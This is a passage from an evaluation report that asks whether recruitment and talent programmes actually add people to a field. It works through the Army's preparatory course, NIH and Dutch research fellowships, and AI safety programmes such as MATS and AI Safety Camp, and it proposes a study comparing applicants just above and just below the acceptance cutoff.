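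The course also takes up recruiters' time. Suppose it brings in 10,000 people who would never otherwise have joined, and each takes as much effort to recruit as any other lower-scoring recruit. If signing one high-quality recruit takes as much effort as signing 3.6 lower-scoring ones, recruiters could have signed about 2,800 high-quality recruits in the same time. Orvis and colleagues assume a ratio of 2.5, which gives 4,000. The Army's net gain would be 6,000 to 7,200 people instead of 10,000. The 3.6 ratio dates from the 1980s, and people who are eager to join but narrowly miss the standard may take less effort to recruit.

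It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the teaching. According to the U.S. Army, students on the academic track raised their scores by an average of 18.5 points in the first year. But the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Army's Future Soldier Preparatory Course* (2025) found that the Army tested trainees less strictly than ordinary applicants. Ordinary applicants whose scores rise by 20 points or more have to take another test to confirm the result, but trainees did not have to. Some trainees retook the test after seven days, despite an Army rule requiring six months between attempts. Until February 2024 the course used only one version of the test, and the drill sergeants who ran study sessions also supervised the exam.

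Some trainees may therefore have passed because they had seen the questions before. The Army would still have gained additional soldiers, but it could have done so more simply by lowering the pass mark. The inspectors also met trainees who could not communicate in English, although the rules excluded anyone who needed English lessons. The Army rejected several of the inspectors' recommendations and said the course met its testing requirements.

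### The shortfall and the recovery

In 2022 and 2023 the services struggled to find enough recruits. Most met their targets again in fiscal year 2024, and by June 2026 recruiting had reached its highest level in 15 years, according to Air Force Times' *Military recruiting hit a 15-year high* (2026). Between the shortfall and the recovery, the services opened preparatory courses, added recruiters and launched new advertising campaigns. Any of these changes may have contributed to the recovery, as may pay, the job market and politics.

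Meeting a target is a poor measure of recovery, because the services set their own targets. The Army's target rose from 57,000 in 2014 to 76,500 in 2018, so a number of recruits that met the target in 2014 could have fallen short in 2018. The number of people who enlisted and their qualifications are better measures.

The next table gives a rough idea of how much each explanation could account for, using effects from the earlier Army studies that Asch summarises. The changes in recruiters, pay and unemployment are only illustrative.

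| Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Preparatory course, 2024 | Up to 25% of all Army recruits |
| 10% more recruiters | About 5% more high-quality recruits |
| Military pay rises by 10% relative to civilian pay | 7% to 11.5% more high-quality recruits |
| Unemployment rises from 3.5% to 4.5% | 3% to 11% more high-quality recruits |

The last three could together produce a strong recovery even if none of them were very large. Researchers cannot simply add up their effects, because recruiters work harder when they are missing their quotas and ease off when the job market shifts in the Army's favour. The effect of advertising is even harder to predict because it depends heavily on how much the Army already spends.

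Comparing the services helps a little. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures for how far each fell short.

| Service | Shortfall | Preparatory course |
|---|---|---|
| Army | About 15,000 in 2022 and 2023 | From August 2022 |
| Navy | About 7,000 in 2023 and 5,000 in 2024 | From April 2023 |
| Air Force | About 3,000 in 2023 | None |
| Marine Corps | None | None |

The Air Force recovered without a course, so something else must have caused its recovery. The Navy had a course throughout fiscal year 2024 and still missed its target. But its course was much smaller than the Army's, with about 6,000 graduates in its first two years, and the shortfall might have been worse without it. Four services with different targets and problems are too few for a reliable comparison.

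Recruits' test scores are more informative, because higher pay, more advertising or a weaker job market should bring in more people at all score levels, while the academic track adds people with low scores. The Army's official figures for 2024 counted course graduates by their later, higher scores. When the inspectors recalculated the figures using recruits' scores at first enlistment, more than 10% of active-duty recruits had scored 30 or below, and fewer than the required 60% had scored 50 or above. This is good evidence that lower-scoring recruits were an important part of the Army's recovery in 2024, though it does not show how many would have joined without the course.

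That check will be harder to repeat. In December 2025 Congress allowed the services to stop counting successful graduates toward the limit on low-scoring recruits. A Senate committee had wanted the Defense Department to report both the original and the improved scores, but Congress left that requirement out of the final law.

The result of the November 2024 presidential election cannot have caused the improvement in recruiting in fiscal year 2024, which ended on 30 September, though it could have helped afterwards. Asch describes a study of Marine Corps enlistment in which voting patterns explained very little of the difference between counties, and Republican-leaning counties produced slightly fewer recruits than similar Democratic ones. This gives some reason to doubt simple political explanations, but the study dates from 2008 and did not test the effect of a new president.

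The Army could measure the effect of the academic track much more directly by comparing people just above and just below the entry cutoff. People who score 21 can take the course, while those who score 20 generally cannot, apart from a small pilot that has ended. Researchers could compare how many from each group are in the Army two years later, using first scores because some people will retake the test. The Army could measure the effect of recruiters by choosing at random which districts get new ones first and raising quotas in only half of those districts.

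## Fellowships and early grants for researchers

The full effect of a research fellowship may take decades to appear, whereas the Army knows within a few years whether a recruit has stayed. But scientists leave an unusually good public record of publications, grants and job titles. Economists and sociologists have used these records to follow both successful and unsuccessful applicants, in one case through almost their whole careers.

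### Doctors avoiding the draft

In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began bringing young doctors to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of research. Members of this Associate Training Program served as officers in the US Public Health Service, which counted as military service. During the Vietnam War, a doctor facing the draft could therefore avoid the Army and Navy by joining the program. About 21% of eligible male medical graduates applied in 1963. By 1971 the share may have been close to 80%, though the evidence for that figure is anecdotal. Once the draft ended, the NIH could not fill the program's places.

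The programme is unusually informative because the draft led many people to apply who had no strong wish to become researchers. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's infectious-disease institute, recalled that he came because he had no choice, and thought he would otherwise have been treating patients in New York. But the studies of job trainees and business owners found that participants are poor judges of what would have happened without a programme.

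*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) studies 3,075 men who reached the final interview between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. It traces the careers of all but 13 up to 2017. The study became possible in 2015, when an archivist found boxes of the unsuccessful applicants' index cards at the National Archives. Researchers had long assumed that these applicants' records no longer existed.

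The NIH did not use a cutoff score, and those who attended had stronger records than those who did not. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each applicant's chance of getting in from his publications, medical school, intended hospital and other details, then gave more weight to people whose outcome was unlikely. Suppose applicants with two publications had an 80% chance of a place. Each one who got in counts as 1.25 people (1 ÷ 0.8), and each one who did not counts as five (1 ÷ 0.2). Out of 100 such applicants, the 80 who got in count as 100 people, and so do the 20 who did not, so both weighted groups have the same number of people with two publications.

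| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| First job in academia | 76% | 57% | +11 points |
| Publications over career | 77.8 | 37.3 | +68% |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 1.77 times the odds |

"Research elite" means winners of a Nobel Prize or certain other major awards and members of the national academies of science or medicine. The comparison group also received plenty of training, some of it in research. Attending lengthened total training by only about six months, so the effects come mainly from training at the NIH rather than elsewhere.

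According to the paper's abstract, participants were twice as likely to choose a research position, but only the odds doubled. If 69% of attendees went into research and the programme accounts for 17 percentage points of that, about 52% would have done so anyway, so attending made them about a third more likely to become researchers. The additional share is 17%, close to the 18% for teaching among recipients of Chile's scholarship.

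The 17 points are also approximate because the weights adjust for another factor, each applicant's chance of leaving research at the end of training. This adjustment makes sense for publications, because it helps separate how much people published from whether they had a research job. It is harder to justify when the outcome is whether they entered research.

The programme also seems to have changed the kind of research people did. Basic science made up 19.9% of attendees' articles and 10.4% of other applicants'. Attendees also had a larger share of articles on "translational" work, which connects laboratory findings with the treatment of patients and was a speciality of the NIH. After weighting, attending increased basic-science articles the most and had little clear effect on ordinary clinical ones.

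### What the interviewers may have seen

These estimates are right only if the interviewers could not spot future researchers from information missing from the records. Azoulay and colleagues argue that they mostly could not. Psychologists have found that unstructured interviews add little information to a CV. In 1979 legislators forced a Texas medical school to take 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and those students did as well as the others. Harold Varmus, a future Nobel laureate, thought he got his NIH place partly because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet.

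The effect on publications was at least as large among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, even though interviewers had little information on which to judge them. The change in research style is also hard to explain by selection, since interviewers would have had to recognise a talent for translational work in people who had barely done any research.

Still, attendees had applied to an average of 3.9 NIH institutes, compared with 2.9 for applicants who did not attend, which may mean that attendees wanted a research career more. Applicants also had to find a laboratory willing to take them, and those who mainly wanted to avoid Vietnam may have found it harder to convince one. No record of the offers survives, so some applicants who did not attend may have turned one down.

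The researchers hoped to get around this problem by using the draft lottery, which assigned men numbers at random by date of birth. If men whose numbers were called had been more likely to attend, the researchers could have compared two similar groups formed by chance. But the lottery did not predict attendance, probably because medical students could postpone their service.

In the raw figures, attendees had about 3.7 times the odds of joining the research elite. Weighting for a few facts from an index card and a CV reduced this to 1.77. Since those few facts explain so much, the interviewers' other impressions, which the records don't show, could explain some of the remaining difference. The programme probably turned some doctors into researchers, but the estimate of 17 points may be too high.

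### Near misses in the Netherlands

The main Dutch research funder, NWO, ranks its applicants, which allows a more convincing comparison. Its Veni grant gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for early success to bring more success, whatever the person's ability.

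| | Narrow winners | Near-miss applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for NWO's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won it | 26% | 10% |
| Success rate of those who applied | 44% | 25% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Eight years later, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in other grants as the near-miss applicants, a difference of about €180,000. Ability probably doesn't explain the gap, because applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did as well as each other. Publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff, so the first grant does not seem to have led to the later ones by improving the winners' published work.

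Part of the gap arose because some near-miss applicants stopped competing. If they had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, closing 30% of the 16-point gap. If the extra applicants had succeeded at the winners' 44% rate, about half the gap would have closed. These are rough limits, since nobody knows how good the missing applications would have been.

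The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) later led a much larger study of 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*, early winners were again more likely to get later funding. Near the cutoff, 20% of early winners got later funding, compared with 18% of unsuccessful applicants, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the advantage came from winners applying more often, and there was no sign that reviewers favoured them. The Dutch gap may therefore be unusually large.

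### When rejection causes the gap

Rejection can discourage applicants, which widens the measured gap between those accepted and those rejected. This may have happened with Teach For America's tutoring fellowship. Random assignment does not remove the problem, because people who lose a lottery can be discouraged too.

Suppose 500 equally suitable students apply for 100 fellowships, and half of them would enter the profession if the programme did not exist. Acceptance raises that share to 60%, and rejection lowers it to 40%. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 20 points and credit the programme with 20 extra entrants. But the programme gained 10 entrants among the 100 students it accepted and lost 40 among the 400 it rejected, so 30 fewer people entered the profession.

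The comparison can also understate the programme's effect. If preparing an application makes people keener, and 55% of the rejected students enter as a result, the gap shrinks to 5 points. The researcher would then report that the programme added five people, when it had added 10 among those it accepted and 20 among those it rejected.

The Dutch figures do not show whether winning raised the share of researchers who applied for a mid-career grant from 40% to 59%, or rejection lowered it from 59% to 40%. Leaving academia or moving abroad does not explain why near-miss applicants applied less often. They had given up on a particular kind of competition, which is a much smaller loss than giving up research.

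The American evidence on whether researchers leave after missing out on a grant is stronger. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares 623 applicants who narrowly missed a major NIH grant with 561 who narrowly won one. Missing out was associated with a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's system. Yet those who missed out and remained published more highly cited papers than the narrow winners.

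The researchers interpret this as partly a benefit of early failure. A simpler explanation is that rejection drove out people whose work was going badly, leaving a stronger group behind. To allow for this, the researchers removed the least successful winners until the same share of each group remained, and the near-miss group was still ahead. But that correction may be too small if rejected scientists stay only when they are doing very well, while winners stay regardless. A study of only the people still in the field could make rejection look good for careers because it would leave out the people whose careers rejection had ended.

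Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. A funder could tell a random half of its near-miss applicants and see whether more of them apply again than in the other half. This would help measure discouragement at almost no cost.

### A fellowship with no visible effect

NWO also runs the Rubicon fellowship, which funds up to two years of research, usually abroad, for people who have just finished a PhD. One of its aims is to keep promising researchers in academia. *Getting off to a flying start?* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,292 applicants from 2005 to 2013 whom assessors had rated good enough to consider. NWO offered fellowships to 697 of them, going down each ranking until the money ran out.

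A cutoff comparison works well here because applicants could not know where the cutoff would fall and could apply only once, so nobody just below it got in on a second attempt. Non and colleagues found that the fellowship had no significant effect on whether people near the cutoff left academia, or on their number of publications, citations or co-authors. They concluded that rejected applicants had found other ways to start an academic career. In this report's terms, most fellows near the cutoff were probably relabelled entrants.

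The measure of leaving academia is crude. It counts people as having left only if they stopped publishing within five years, so a scientist who publishes from a company laboratory counts as an academic. The researchers also could not find publication records for 12% of rejected applicants and about 5% of successful ones. But this difference did not appear at the cutoff, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that everyone missing had left. They could still have missed a small effect.

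A British study found a similar pattern. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 814 finalists for early-career awards from the Medical Research Council, using weighting like that in the NIH study. Winners later raised more research money but did not publish more or receive more citations overall. Among women, however, winners were cited more than the other finalists.

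Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. Their careers are among the best evidence of what winners would have done without the award, so excluding them probably makes the award look more effective. That makes it more striking that the study found no overall effect on publications.

More money for people who already have a place may matter even less. Chandler (2018) compared Canadian doctoral students just above and below the score needed for a larger scholarship, and found no evidence that the larger sum made them more likely to finish their PhD within five or nine years.

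### Reaching students earlier

Rubicon applicants had already spent years training as researchers. Programmes that give undergraduates laboratory experience might change more careers, because undergraduates have committed much less to research. Students who choose laboratory work are usually keener on science to begin with, so comparing them with their classmates is an unreliable way to measure a programme's effect.

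*Exposure to Science and Scientific Careers* (Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff, 2025) used minimum wage rises in American states to separate the effect of laboratory experience from that of students' keenness. After a rise, university laboratories employed 7.4% fewer undergraduates, and the students affected graduated with 18.1% less laboratory experience. One fewer quarter (about three months) in a laboratory reduced the chance of going on to doctoral study by 7 percentage points.

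That is a large effect for three months of part-time work. The estimate is correct only if the minimum wage changed students' careers solely through laboratory jobs. A higher minimum wage also makes other jobs pay better, and some students may have used that money to postpone or avoid further study. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Minimum Wage Changes on University Research Labs* (Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff, 2024), also found that laboratories seemed to take on more graduate students instead, which should if anything have raised doctoral study.

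The effects were weaker among students in the Federal Work-Study scheme, which supports the explanation based on experience. The government subsidises these students' wages, so a higher minimum wage gave laboratories less reason to drop them.

Together, the studies suggest that a programme adds more researchers when it reaches people who have not yet chosen research. The tutoring results at Teach For America fit this, since tutoring had little effect on students already training as teachers. But the studies of research programmes differ in country, decade and method as well as in how committed people were, so this is a reasonable guess.

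### Few places, mentors and money

Teach For America and the Army recruit thousands of people a year, whereas the NIH programme had 229 trainees at its peak. Much of its value probably came from a handful of them. Seven attendees won Nobel Prizes, and nobody in the comparison group did. If the groups had been equally able and the programme had no effect, there would have been about a 4% chance that all seven winners were attendees, who were the larger group. Since the attendees were stronger from the start, the prizes are weak evidence of the programme's effect.

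A smaller fellowship could learn almost nothing about its effect by counting the fellows who join the research elite. Based on the NIH figures, a class of 60 would eventually produce about five such people instead of about three. Chance could easily create or hide a difference of two people, and the result would take decades. Counting everyone who enters research gives an answer sooner, but this measure gives the same weight to a future Nobel laureate and a mediocre researcher.

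Researchers also need expensive support long after they are recruited. Attendees of the NIH programme later won an average of $12.4 million each in NIH grants, compared with $4.5 million for the others. Much of that money would otherwise have paid for other scientists' work, so the attendees' extra publications overstate the gain to science. The Dutch winners' better chance of becoming professors also overstates the gain if universities would have filled those posts anyway. Jobs were less scarce for the NIH's trainees because American medical schools more than doubled their faculty between 1975 and 2005.

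Fellowships can add places more easily than they can add good mentors. An earlier version of *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) describes a campus with an expert on almost every subject, generous funding and little teaching to do, where the draft had gathered many of the country's best young doctors. If a fellowship doubles its intake without finding more mentors of that quality, each fellow gets less of their time, and the effect measured on the first 50 fellows may overstate the effect on the next 50.

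## What AI safety talent programmes have measured

AI safety work includes research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, tests of what those systems can do, and policy work on how to govern them. Like the NIH's programmes, many AI safety talent programmes place newcomers with experienced researchers, though for weeks or months instead of years. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, according to an unsigned MATS analysis of its selection process. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a programme whose fellows spent January to April on supervised research into AI governance.

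Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports many of these programmes. According to Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, though that includes money for conferences, student groups and careers advice. Thomas-Walters (2026) estimates in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that at least $70 million has gone into the talent programmes, and cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research programmes in 2026.

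### An audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, used AI to search for the published results of 17 of them, then checked every figure against the original page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
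| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Some programmes may have unpublished findings. The list counts Kairos and SPAR, a mentorship programme that Kairos runs, separately, so the 17 are not all independent organisations. Neither point affects the main finding that nobody had published a comparison with people who did not take part.

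Many of the published figures also lack basic details. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define these roles or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives a denominator (58 of 83 alumni), but only in an appeal for donations.

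None of the 17 had published anything on displacement. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it had not otherwise been considering. These cases don't show that the organisations' next choices would have been worse. Żurek's review suggests that the field is mainly short of senior mentors, grantmakers and experienced operations staff. If so, displacement could be high among the junior researchers whom most fellowships train.

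Thomas-Walters also thought that the best-funded programmes shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the camp did this because its fundraising was largely unsuccessful. He added that MATS has the most money of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data. Both could be right, since a programme whose funder already trusts it has little reason to pay for a public study.

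ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment includes a survey response rate, an attempt to adjust for people who did not respond, the full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, but after it ran the courses. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

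### What MATS alumni reported

MATS's 2024 alumni survey is the most detailed one published for any fellowship. It covered people who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or control (limiting the harm if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and MATS combined the two groups to get 78%.

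That 78% of respondents is about 56 people, out of roughly 157 alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't respond were working in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. The figure also depends on what counts as working in the field. Among the scholars who stayed on for a MATS extension in 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, so a programme could reasonably report either 61% or 83%.

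The survey covered MATS's influence on publications and job applications, but the published results do not include the share of alumni who would have been in the field anyway. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The most common type of publication was a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The combined figure is hard to interpret because someone who saw only a one-in-five chance that their publication depended on the programme could honestly answer "possibly". A fellow who would have entered the field anyway, but written about something else or published a few months later, could also give either answer.

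The employment results have a similar problem. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details, at most about 25 people, had accepted an offer. Only 8% said that MATS had not contributed to their progress, but it may have contributed to the success of people who would have found similar jobs without it.

Another result is that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant result, because people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. But the question was whether they would have joined MATS unpaid, not what they would have done if MATS had not existed. Even if the stipend made no difference to whether these alumni joined, the fellowship could still have been their only way into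 the field, and that might be why they would have joined unpaid.

Kidd had earlier suggested that the right comparison is with junior researchers who apply for a grant and move to a research hub hoping to find a mentor. Kidd also noted that many rejected applicants were very proficient, and that some had already done AI safety research. If most fellows would otherwise have sought a grant and a mentor on their own, few of them are additional entrants, and the programme's value lies mainly in making them better researchers or getting them started sooner.

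Kidd said much the same in his reply to the audit, describing MATS's main goal as getting people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. That is a reasonable aim, but judging whether MATS achieves it requires evidence on how long similar people take without the fellowship. In the survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Neither figure measures how soon they entered the field. Rejected applicants also often reapply. In *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, MATS reports that about 26% of its 2026 applicants (569 people) had applied before. If one of them gets in at the second attempt, accepting them the first time would have brought their start forward by a round or two.

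A programme's measured effect can depend on whether one counts new entrants or new jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. But according to Bergal's account of his career, he had studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work and was already doing safety research on the side with a grant before he joined MATS. MATS therefore probably did not bring him into the field. If he is right about Apollo, though, MATS may have added every job there, a much larger effect than adding one researcher.

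MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The published analysis gives no response rate and describes the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Its written summary puts the share of respondents working at an AI safety organisation at 50% to 80% or more in each cohort, but its table gives a range of 83% to 100%. The table's figures add up to about 101 of 106 people at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced AI systems), so at least 81 people must be in both categories. Some may be safety researchers at AI companies, but the discrepancy between the summary and the table makes these figures too unreliable to quote as a placement rate.

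The answers about how MATS had helped are more informative. Better research or technical skills received the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The last three can help a fellow beat another candidate to a job without adding anyone to the field. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis.

### Who changed course after AI Safety Camp

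AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to estimate how many participants became researchers because of it. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, concluded that 5% to 10% did, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each.

Besides using a survey, they looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended three earlier camps, all held online, and searched for publications on AI or AI safety. They found that 21 people had none before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they were left with 8 of the 101 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction.

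Only 24 of the camp's 249 participants, about 10%, responded to the survey. Four said the camp had been pivotal in their move into alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Those four are 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp was not pivotal for anyone who did not reply.

The 7.9% is a careful count of career changes, but it doesn't measure how many the camp caused. People apply to a research camp when they are thinking of moving into research, so some would have published within a few years anyway. If 15 of 101 similar people who never attended had also gone from no publications to at least one over the same period, the camp's effect would be 6 people, not 21. Excluding people with research experience is an attempt to allow for this, but it would leave out an experienced machine-learning researcher who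 switched to safety because of the camp and still count a student who had always planned to work in safety.

Counting only publications also misses people who went into policy or engineering. With only eight cases, the margin of error from chance alone would run from about 4% to 15%.

The cost is even less certain. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000:

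| | 5% become researchers because of the camp | 10% become researchers because of the camp |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 budget | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 budget | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

Their headline range uses the two middle figures. With the survey's most cautious rate of 1.6%, the cost would be $37,500 to $187,500. They compared the camp favourably with grants of $53,000 a year that pay people to improve their skills, even on the generous assumption that every such grant produces a new researcher. They could not find a comparable figure for MATS.

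Holton and Yagudin warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety and that its apparent successes might have happened without it. They could not judge the quality of the research. They disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp and that its organisers had been invited to comment before publication. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, and was surprised by the number of clear examples. The assessment gives good reason to think that the camp brought some people into the field, but the 5% to 10% figure comes from informed judgement rather than measurement.

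A comparison group would have helped. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was a 2024 study of EAGx conferences, which are for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees and non-attendees and compared how much each group changed over time.

This comparison allows for growing public interest in AI, which would affect both groups, but not for people choosing to attend just as they are becoming more committed. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not use the conferences' admissions process, which might have offered a fairer comparison. They also studied a much shorter and broader event than a research fellowship, so a funder can learn little about MATS from their study.

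### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* made explicit guesses about what students would do with and without a programme, and calculated the difference in quality-adjusted research years. One quality-adjusted research year is a year of full-time work, done today, by an average research scientist on a topic of standard relevance to safety. Work counts for less if it is done later, by a less able researcher or on a less relevant topic.

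A simple example in the paper shows how the calculation works. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. With the programme, any who succeed work on a relevant topic. Without it, they work on something of no value to safety:

10 × (0.02 × 58 × 1 − 0.02 × 58 × 0) = 11.6 research years

This comes to 58 research years per $1 million. The estimate assumes that students are equally likely to become scientists with or without the programme, so the whole benefit comes from assuming that they would otherwise spend none of their careers on relevant topics. If they would have spent half their careers on those topics anyway, the benefit would fall to 5.8 research years.

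The full models have many more inputs, including the chances that a student pursues safety research seriously, gets into a leading PhD programme and finds a research job. These are the results.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
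| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

The Center for AI Safety based its inputs on surveys of people who run such programmes and on its own staff's judgement, and called them "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". Staff came up with most of them after a moment's thought, then adjusted them to be consistent with one another. They had not discussed the figures for the Atlas Fellowship with its main organisers. The model compares outcomes with and without each programme, but uses no data on rejected applicants or similar students. A student group may well be better value than a $9 million fellowship for teenagers, if only because it costs much less per person, but the model cannot confirm that either programme adds anyone to the field.

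Holton compared these results with the AI Safety Camp estimate. Assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and provides ten quality-adjusted years, the camp produces about 333 research years per $1 million. This is close to the 340 for undergraduate stipends, but the match is weak support for either estimate because the ten years was an assumption. The figure for the summer course is 19, although Holton thought it was similar to the camp's.

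The models are more useful for estimating how much speed is worth. The Center for AI Safety treated research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed. On that assumption, helping five people start otherwise identical careers a year earlier is worth as much as adding one new researcher. If the fellowship saves each person only six months, the equivalent is between nine and ten people. MATS could therefore achieve a lot without adding many people to the field, but only if it saves its fellows substantial time. Someone who expects AI to transform research within a few years would use a higher discount rate and value speed more.

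### What funders know

Some of the best evidence may be private. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but had never published the results. He argued that Coefficient Giving's staff might be better at this than an independent evaluator, because judging AI safety research takes detailed technical knowledge and even experts disagree about which research has helped. That is a good reason to have specialists assess the quality of fellows' work, but it is much less relevant to finding out whether rejected applicants got jobs in the field, which mostly takes a list of applicants and time to follow them up.

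Coefficient has published some results from its 2023 survey, which asked people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, to name the four most important influences on their careers. According to Bergal, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Among the 329 people in the published breakdown, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Six people, or 2%, named MATS, which was then about two years old.

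Respondents wrote their own answers, so no list of options prompted them to credit a programme. But the survey included only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to. Suppose 1,000 students join a university group and 80 later work in AI safety, compared with 75 of 1,000 similar students elsewhere. The group has added five people, but all 80 might name it as a major influence.

Bergal considers the results strong evidence that such programmes can change careers, and the personal accounts published with the results strongly suggest that they sometimes do. The accounts also include people who entered the field sooner because of a programme. One person Bergal quotes would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but credited a Coefficient grant and the GovAI fellowship with making them useful much faster. Bergal could not share the survey's written answers, which might have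 shown how common such cases were.

Keeping evaluations private matters most when a few funders support much of a field. Outsiders cannot tell whether Coefficient compared MATS fellows with rejected applicants, relied on alumni's opinions or simply judged the quality of their research. Other donors and programmes therefore cannot learn from any comparison it made, or point out that one is missing. Other researchers can correct published studies, as Dertouzos did when he reanalysed the military's advertising test and reached a different conclusion. Coefficient has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how programmes monitor their results. Even a short description of how it evaluated MATS, with no personal details, would let other funders see whether it has seriously examined who would have entered the field anyway.

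## Could AI safety fellowships be tested the same way

Fellowships already hold most of the information researchers would need to find out what happens to rejected applicants. After the audit, Thomas-Walters proposed a cutoff comparison much like the one at Teach For America. Several fellowships would pool the scores they gave past applicants, and researchers would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. They would use public records to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Publications would be a secondary outcome.

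### The proposed study

Using public records avoids the low response rates that weakened the Teach For America survey. Coffman and colleagues showed that searching these records can work, though it took seven assistants 13 months. AI systems could now do much of that work.

The researchers would need to publish their definition of AI safety work before looking up anyone's career. Depending on the definition, MATS could have reported that either 61% or 83% of the same group of scholars were doing such work. The hardest cases to classify are AI company jobs that have little to do with safety, and further fellowships, since some people move from one fellowship to the next without taking a job. The programmes should also agree in advance to share their data and publish the result. Otherwise, one of them could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was flattering.

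Whoever classifies the jobs should not know which applicants got places. LinkedIn profiles usually list the fellowship, so an assistant could copy out each person's job title, employer and duties at 18 months and show only those to whoever is classifying the jobs.

Consent is another difficulty, because applicants supplied their details to get a place, not to take part in research. Thomas-Walters thinks a fellowship would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that it had a legitimate interest in using the data, and that the analysis should conceal people's identities. Asking for fresh consent could create the same problem as surveys, since people pleased with their careers may be more willing to agree. Future applicants could give consent by ticking a box on the application form.

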